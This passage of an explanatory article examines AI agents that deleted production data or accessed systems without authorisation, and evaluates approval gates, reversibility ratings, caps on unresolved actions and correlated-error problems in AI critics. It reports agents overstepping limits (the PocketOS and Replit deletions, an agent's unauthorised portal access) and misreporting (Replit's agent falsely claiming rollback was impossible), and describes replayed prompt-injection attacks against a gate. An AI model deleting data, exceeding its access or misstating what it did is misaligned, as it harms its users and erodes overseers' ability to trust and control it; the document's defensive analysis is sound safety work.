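When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent wrote it knowing the outcome, in answer to a question that implied it had made a mistake, and a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason led to the action. The command is much better evidence, and both companies have published it.

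In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms for Railway that the agent used a token with access to the whole account. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.

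Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers, whereas Abdelwahab lists some limited to a single workspace or project. He admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. But none of the tokens he lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, which was the limit PocketOS needed.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April that Railway had restored the data. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours.

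### Replit and later cases

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using in a trial of the company's service. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. He said the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones and building a mode in which the agent could only plan.

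The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY (2025) reproduces his later post saying that the rollback had worked.

An agent's role is less certain in a case from October 2026. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports a Swedish newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an agent deleted the finished season of a reality show from the production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that files had disappeared and that the backup system had failed, but blamed human factors. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, and TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027.

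Nobody has a reliable count of such cases. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, the security company Cyera found 137 public reports of real damage to companies up to May 2026, 65 of them involving deleted data. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the company incidents it studied. This is plausible for deletions, but the estimate holds only if the person would have refused. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject.

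If its own explanation is right, the PocketOS agent misjudged how far its action reached. Replit's agent misjudged whether anyone could undo the damage. A gate therefore shouldn't rely on ratings from the agent whose action it is checking.

### What a gate can see

The prompt for PocketOS's agent included instructions not to run destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. A gate is a separate program that receives the tool's name and arguments for each call and can hold the call back.

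*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Huang and Zhou would sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The low-risk list reduces the number of requests people have to review, which matters because people who receive too many start approving them without reading.

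Some tools already carry a simple rating under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools. A tool's maker can mark it as read-only, destructive, or dealing with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point to the standard's warning against trusting these marks unless their source is trustworthy. The marks also don't show how to undo an action, who can undo it, or for how long. Railway's two ways of deleting a volume would both count as destructive, although a customer could undo only one.

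### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a more detailed rating, called Reversibility Classes, and have drafted a registry of tools that uses it.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example from the registry | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor can restore the earlier state exactly | Saving a version of some files in Git | Act, then notify |
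| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the list of changes that Git is about to save | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Running any command that changes a database | Never act alone |

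R3 also covers changes to access rights and service availability. The program that enforces the classes is simpler than the suggested policy. By default, it refers anything rated R2 or higher to a person and leaves R0 and R1 to existing permissions.

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody recorded the whole earlier state, the actor can restore that state with its existing access and without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion failed all three requirements because the company had no recent copy it could reach, only Railway could restore the data, and rental customers were already at the counter. The deletion rates R3 if the rater knows about Railway's off-site copies and R4 otherwise. In either case, the gate would have referred it to a person.

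The agent bypassed the tools Railway had prepared for agents and sent its request from a command line. The scheme rates an unrecognised call R4, so a gate applying the scheme would have stopped the request, but only if it also covered the command line. A hosting company can do better by checking calls on its own side, where they arrive from every tool.

The same tool can be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments, so the registry includes rules that lower the class for particular forms of a call. For example, a file-editing tool has a preview option that changes nothing. The rules run in a fixed order, and the first match counts. A call that matches no rule keeps the class for the worst the tool can do. Waghmare and Sufi warn against rules that look only for suspicious words. Even a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can call a function that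 changes data.

An action's arguments also don't always show how far it reaches. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was clearing a test folder in September 2026. The folder contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other locations. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If it is accurate, a rule that permitted deletions inside the test folder would have allowed the command.

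### Saving the earlier state first

A team can lower an action's class to R1 by arranging a backup of what the action will change. The team must declare what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The gate then waits for confirmation that the backup exists, and if the backup fails, the action returns to its original class. The classifier only checks for this confirmation, so the team has to build the backup. A backup can't lower the class of an action that discloses information.

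NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to correct page numbers and returned from lunch to find a year of notes and his current syllabus gone. He restored them from the old versions that Dropbox keeps, which he had not set up for this purpose.

Restoring a saved copy can erase work that people have done since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit in another paragraph, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. Putting back the saved file erased the later work every time. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left that edit in place. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to decide.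 In a similar test with a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the two states would have reported success.

The tests also revealed an exception to one of the registry's ratings. Undoing a Git commit normally works, but doing so during a merge loses the record that the merge was in progress.

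### What the tests of the classes show

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. It rates 333 of them R0, 115 R4 and only 31 R1. Waghmare and Sufi could compare their ratings for 481 tools with ratings calculated from the makers' labels, and the two differed for 118. For ten tools that the registry rates irreversible, the maker's label was read-only. The comparison does not show which rating is right, because the registry is a draft written with AI assistance.

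Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. He rated 148 of them, and 75 of his ratings matched the registry. This is not an independent test, because he is a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions first. He reviewed all 31 R1 tools, kept one in that class and moved the other 30 higher. R1 is the highest class that the default gate allows without approval, so if he is right, nearly all of these tools need human approval.

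Waghmare and Sufi tested the gate by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs from two sets of benchmark tasks. In 949 of the runs, the data the agent read contained hidden hostile instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 of those 47 they could identify the action responsible. The gate would have paused all 29 actions. A simple rule that pauses every change but no reads would have paused 18 of them.

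The other 11 all depend on treating a web fetch as a possible way to send data out. Fetching a page looks like a read, but an agent can leak a secret by including it in the address it requests. The gate therefore raises to R4 any call that could send data out once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web fetches as ordinary reads, the result fell back to 18. So the improvement came from tracking the agent's earlier actions, not from the five classes.

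The classes did not reduce the number of interruptions either. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the plain rule. That is about 1.6 requests per run, or more than one call in five. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The replay could not show what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next, so it provides no evidence that the gate reduces harm.

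### GuardedAct's score

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combine reach and reversibility in a single number. Their system, GuardedAct, is for repairing failures in an online service made up of many smaller ones. A language model proposes several repairs, chosen from five types of action. GuardedAct tries each one on a simulated copy of the service for 60 simulated seconds, then calculates a score:

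1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the blast radius. It counts the services that become much slower or return many more errors, weighting each by its traffic and by how much of the simulated minute the problem lasts. Bmax is the largest B among the repairs proposed for the same incident. The reversibility r runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the type of action. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and a person reviews the others.

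A restart has r = 0.10. If it has the largest blast radius of the proposed repairs, it scores 1 − 1 × 0.90 = 0.10 and goes to a person. If its blast radius is 40% of the largest, it scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.64 and runs.

| Action | r | Score at full reach | Runs automatically if B is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax |
| Moving work off a server | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
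| Sending traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.30 | 57% |
| Limiting requests | 0.45 | 0.45 | 73% |
| Restoring an earlier configuration | 0.90 | 0.90 | Any size |

The score can never fall below r, so GuardedAct restores an earlier configuration without asking, no matter how much harm the simulation predicts. This is too permissive because a rollback can make an outage worse, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

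Measuring B against the other proposals is also questionable. An operator could instead pick a fixed blast radius, say 5, to count as full reach in every incident. The table compares the two methods for a restart.

| B of the restart | Largest B proposed | GuardedAct's score | Score with a fixed maximum of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10, ask | 0.91, run |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10, ask | 0.64, run |
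| 2 | 5 | 0.64, run | 0.64, run |
| 4 | 10 | 0.64, run | 0.28, ask |

Under GuardedAct's method, a person has to review the nearly harmless restart in the first row. The restart in the last row does eight times as much damage but runs automatically, because the model also proposed something worse. The restart is equally harmful in the second and third rows, and only the other proposed actions differ. Including one drastic action in the list therefore makes all the others look safer.

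In 500 trials on a test application with five kinds of injected fault, the service recovered 87.4% of the time with GuardedAct, compared with 64% when the model's repairs ran unchecked. Repairs harmed 5.2% of previously healthy services with GuardedAct, down from 25.6% without it. But GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to a person, while the unchecked model sent none. Cai and colleagues don't explain how these people made their decisions, so part of the benefit may come from the reviewers. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to under 2% but raised the share of actions needing a person from 5% to 80%.

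### Reversibility when the user changes course

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead studies what happens when a user changes an agent's instructions while it is working. It sorts actions into four classes. Reading a file is "idempotent", setting a flag is reversible, booking a ticket with a cancellation fee is compensable, and deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. The first label is confusing because programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of most deletions.

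If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, its class by definition determines whether the agent can ignore it, reverse it or compensate for it. In the last class, the agent cannot fully satisfy the user. Once the action has been taken, a more capable model cannot make the conflict easier to resolve, but a better tool can, for example by offering a way to cancel.

Zhai and colleagues measure a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools in the first two classes. If nine of 12 tools are in those classes, the ratio is 0.75, and they infer that at least a quarter of the agent's actions will have an unavoidable downside if the instructions change. But the ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. The agent might never use the other three tools, or might use one of them for every step.

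### A deletion that takes a month to notice

None of these schemes scores the delay before an action's effects can be observed. The registry of Reversibility Classes can record how long an undo remains available, but not how long it would take someone to notice that it is needed. GuardedAct measures only the harm that occurs within its simulated minute. Zhai and colleagues' classes do not include delay, and Huang and Zhou's gate uses only reversibility and damage.

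Suppose a car rental company keeps its bookings on one Railway volume and its mileage records on another. Only the invoicing program reads the mileage records, once a month. On 3 May an agent deletes one of the volumes by mistake, and under Railway's new rule the company has until 5 May to undo the deletion. Deletion is not one of GuardedAct's five actions, but its formula works for any action. In this example, r = 0.10 and another proposed action sets Bmax.

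| | Bookings | Mileage records |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of harm | Within minutes | 31 May, when invoicing fails |
| Can the company still undo it then? | Yes | No |
| Reversibility Classes | R3, because a live service stops: ask | R1, because the company can restore it and no outsider is affected: run |
| GuardedAct's formula | 0.10 at full reach: ask | 1.00, because B is zero in the first minute: run |
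| Revisable by Design | Reversible | Reversible |

When B is zero, GuardedAct's formula gives the highest score for any r, so even a deletion with no undo would pass. Under both schemes for deciding whether to ask a person, someone reviews the deletion that the company would have noticed and reversed within the hour, while the one that becomes permanent on 5 May runs without review.

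## Approving AI agent actions whose harm may show late

An AI agent can repeat a harmful action thousands of times before the first sign of harm appears. An approval gate that rates each action separately does not prevent this, because every repetition gets the same rating as the first. The team also needs to limit how many actions the agent can have at once whose outcomes are still unknown.

### Separate planning, checking and acting

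Drexler proposes that people divide a large task into roles rather than give it to one AI system that plans and acts by itself. He calls this arrangement an open agency. Some AI models propose different plans, and separate critics compare them and help people choose one. Other systems carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a time limit, while independent monitors follow the results so that people can revise the plan.

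His everyday example is travel planning, in which an AI system suggests trips, helps choose one and then books it. He expects the same pattern to work for building a factory or developing a drug. Plans have to be written out for the next system to use, so people can usually read them too and reject any that are badly explained. In the PocketOS case, a critic would have seen the proposal to delete a storage volume before anything ran.

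Monitoring is the weak point, because a checkpoint can reveal only harm that has already appeared. In the example of the rental company's deleted mileage records, daily checkpoints that look for failures would find nothing for four weeks.

### How many actions come before the first warning

Multiplying an agent's rate of actions by the delay gives the number of actions it has taken when the first harm appears. Suppose an agent misunderstands a field in a customer database, and the first complaint comes three days after its first wrong write. By then it has made 14,400 writes if it works at 200 an hour, or 30 if it works at ten a day. If somebody reads the complaints only once a day, the totals can reach 19,200 and 40.

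Repair time grows in proportion to the number of writes. At two minutes a record, one person can check 30 writes in an hour and would need 480 hours, or twelve 40-hour weeks, to check 14,400.

Three days may be optimistic, since two sets of incidents from 2026, both during AI companies' internal tests, took months to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct when people learned of an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) gives the date of the public announcement. The other dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

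| | OpenAI, Australian portal | Anthropic, three test incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | From April |
| Company knew | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Company notified those affected | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public learned of it | 24 September | 30 July |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for how it handled its response. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April it happened. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

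Both companies found these incidents when they reviewed old records after a separate incident in July. The evidence was already in those records, so a team estimating the delay before discovery should use the time until somebody will check, which may be much longer than the time until somebody could. These cases do not show how long discovery usually takes, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered. An agent taking 200 actions an hour would take 259,200 actions in 54 days.

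### A cap on unresolved actions

An action counts as unresolved until the team has checked its outcome or the longest plausible delay has passed without any sign of harm. Some risk remains even then, as the formula for quiet periods shows, but the team has to stop counting the action at some point.

If an agent takes n actions a day and each stays unresolved for D days, then nD actions are unresolved at any time. Let c be the cost of one bad action and L the most the company is willing to lose before anyone notices a fault. In the worst case every unresolved action is bad, so the company can allow at most L ÷ c unresolved actions at once, which limits the agent to a sustained rate of L ÷ (cD) actions a day.

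If a wrong write costs $5 to repair and the company is willing to lose $3,000, the cap is 600 unresolved writes. With a three-day delay, that allows 200 writes a day. An agent that starts at 200 an hour reaches the cap after three hours and has to wait.

Assuming that all 600 writes are bad is safer for any action an agent repeats, because an agent that has misunderstood a field is likely to get it wrong every time. If the company instead assumed that one write in 100 went wrong at random, it could allow 60,000 unresolved writes with an expected loss of only $3,000, but it would lose $300,000 if all of them were wrong.

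Each kind of action needs its own cap on how many can be unresolved at once, because some kinds take much longer to resolve than others. A code change may be resolved ten minutes later, when its tests finish, while a price change can stay unresolved until customers get their monthly bills. Under a shared cap, price changes would soon take up all the places and block code changes.

The count of unresolved writes should include everything an action affects, so one command that changes 10,000 rows counts as 10,000. A single cap should cover all the company's agents together, because five agents with a cap of 600 each could have 3,000 unresolved writes. When the first harm appears, the gate stops that kind of action and the team inspects the other unresolved actions.

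### A procedure for late harm

1. Hold the effect where possible. An email can wait in an outbox, and new records can go into a separate table that no other program reads yet. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also suggests cancellation windows for transactions.

2. Keep the earlier state for longer than the plausible delay. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of whatever a destructive action is about to change. The paper accepts that this does not work for sent emails and other effects outside the system, and recommends human approval for those that nobody can undo. Restarting the agent from a checkpoint is no substitute. As Zhai and colleagues point out, engineers can always return an agent's own memory to an earlier point, but they can undo only some of its effects on the world.

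3. Cap the unresolved actions of each kind.

4. Look for early signs. The rental company could run its invoicing program on a copy of the data every night and discard the invoices, which would expose the missing mileage records within a day. People affected by an action can help too. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier, so that a customer can dispute it without access to the agent's internal records.

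5. Add a second check that does not share the faults of the first. It should use different evidence, such as the bank's record of a payment instead of the agent's description of it.

6. Keep the risk rating where it is when earlier steps succeed, which Rogers failed to do. Late harm makes early success even weaker evidence, because an action taken this morning with a three-day delay has not succeeded yet.

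The person who approves an action should also see how the team would recover from it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier systems that undo agents' work. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a plan and runs these actions in reverse order if the plan fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions and uses a severity measure to decide whether to keep or revert each group of actions. Presumably neither would react to harm that appears after it has accepted the work. *POLAR* proposes a system that works out the recovery steps beforehand, so the approver can inspect them.

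Most of this procedure is based on analogy with changes made by people and ordinary programs. Holds, backups and stable risk ratings address failures that have happened at companies such as Atlassian, Google and Rogers, and an agent's deletion destroys data in the same way as an engineer's. So far only arithmetic supports the cap, and nobody seems to have published a trial of it with agents. Trials with AI models have covered three narrower topics: undoing an agent's edits, which Waghmare and Sufi tested; how well people review an agent's requests; and how often models make the same mistakes.

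### Three examples

Suppose an agent proposes to point a shop's DNS address record at a new server, drop an old column from a customer database, and tell 50,000 customers about a new price. The record has a TTL of one day, so resolvers can cache it for that long.

| | DNS change | Schema change | Mass email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Lower the TTL and wait a day before changing the address | Stop using the column but keep it through a quarter-end | Leave the emails in an outbox for an hour |
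| Earlier state | Keep the old server running for a week | Keep a copy of the column for a year | Keep the text and the list of recipients, for a correction |
| Cap | One unresolved change per zone | One dropped column per database | 500 recipients to begin with |
| Early sign | Lookups through a resolver with an empty cache | Last year's reports, run on a copy without the column | Replies and calls from the first 500 |
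| Second check | Compare the address with the list of running servers | Search the log of database queries for the column's name | Look up the price in the billing system |

A cap of one suits the DNS change because a second change during the first one's TTL would make it hard to tell which had caused a fault. A cloud service that updates its records every few minutes could not work this way, but it could set a higher cap for replacing one address among many and keep the cap of one for deletions and changes to signing keys.

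The query log is the best second check for the column because it records what programs actually request. Another agent reading the company's code might agree that nothing uses the column and still miss a library that queries it, as GitHub's engineers did in August 2025.

The email is the hardest to undo. A correction can only compensate for a mistake, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Customers who read the wrong price may cancel before the correction arrives. Sending 500 emails a day would take 100 days, so the team could instead send 500, wait a day for replies, send 5,000 and then send the rest. It can raise the cap this way because every batch contains the same email. Next month's email is a different change, so its cap starts at 500 again.

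### People approve almost everything

Any procedure that asks people for permission runs into what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. In auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

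Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the check's. Perhaps some commands looked harmless, so both the check and the testers missed them.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The trial also used obviously dangerous commands, whereas a wrong price in a database looks like any other price. The check's 89% is therefore weak evidence about harm that shows late.

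Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read plans. It makes sense to have a person approve the plan, the cap for each kind of action and any increase in a cap, and to leave individual actions to automated checks. At 200 writes an hour, spending ten seconds on each would take a person 33 minutes of every hour.

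### The cost in speed

Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. The actual benefit may be smaller, because teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive. A cap can slow work far more than auto mode speeds it up. In the database example, the cap cuts the agent from 4,800 writes a day to 200.

The team can recover most of that speed by finding out sooner whether the writes were correct. If a program compares each batch with the original documents within three hours, an agent making 200 writes an hour has at most 600 unresolved and never has to wait. An automatic repair that reduces the cost of a wrong write from $5 to 50 cents would also help, because the same $3,000 would then allow 6,000 unresolved writes.

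The cap slows coding agents less because their changes usually wait to be merged anyway. A pull request affects nobody until somebody merges it, so an agent can write code at full speed while the cap applies to merged changes. A company that wants the same speed elsewhere can have agents prepare changes in a separate copy of the system and release them in batches.

Some actions, such as blocking an attack, cannot wait. The team can set a higher cap for them in advance and accept the larger possible loss.

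### Checkers that make the same mistakes

In an open agency, the planner and the critic are separate roles, but Drexler notes that the same model could fill both. A critic that is a copy of the planner may approve the planner's mistakes. Suppose the planner's own review misses 10% of bad actions. If a second check also misses 10% and the two err independently, 1% of bad actions get through, but if the second check misses 60% of what the first one missed, 6% do.

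*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often coding agents' mistakes coincide by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same program, a simulated missile-launch decision. Coding agents using various models and three programming languages wrote 48 versions. Two or more versions failed on the same input for 429 of the million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their faults were independent. Most of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

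Combining programs still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. The original human programmers had also shared many mistakes with one another, so replacing the AI critic with a person who reads the same ambiguous instructions may not solve the problem.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. That figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

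A critic of actions with late harm has to predict the future, and different models' errors may be even more alike on that task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The questions were not about an agent's own actions, so the correlation may be different for those.

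Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincided more often between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both papers studied models that are now outdated, but their results agree with the 2026 trials.

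A different model is a better critic than a copy of the agent's own model, and a check that uses different evidence is better still. For example, a program that looks up the price in the billing system cannot repeat a language model's misreading of an email. But the program can have bugs, as Facebook's audit tool did, so it needs regular testing too.

### When nobody can estimate the delay

The cap depends on D, but a new kind of action may have no past incidents from which to estimate D. The team can still find a minimum for D by asking when somebody will next use the result. For payroll data, that may be the end of the month.

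If nobody can name such a date, no action can be cleared just by waiting. The cap then applies to the agent's total writes, so after 600 it stops until somebody has inspected its work. The team could check a random sample of 300. If they find no faults, the fault rate is probably below 1%, and the team may allow another 600.

Reviewing a random sample is enough to catch common, minor mistakes, but not rare, serious ones. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had reached real organisations. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of those six. For actions that could do such harm, the team has to search every record, and should do it on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for an incident at another company.
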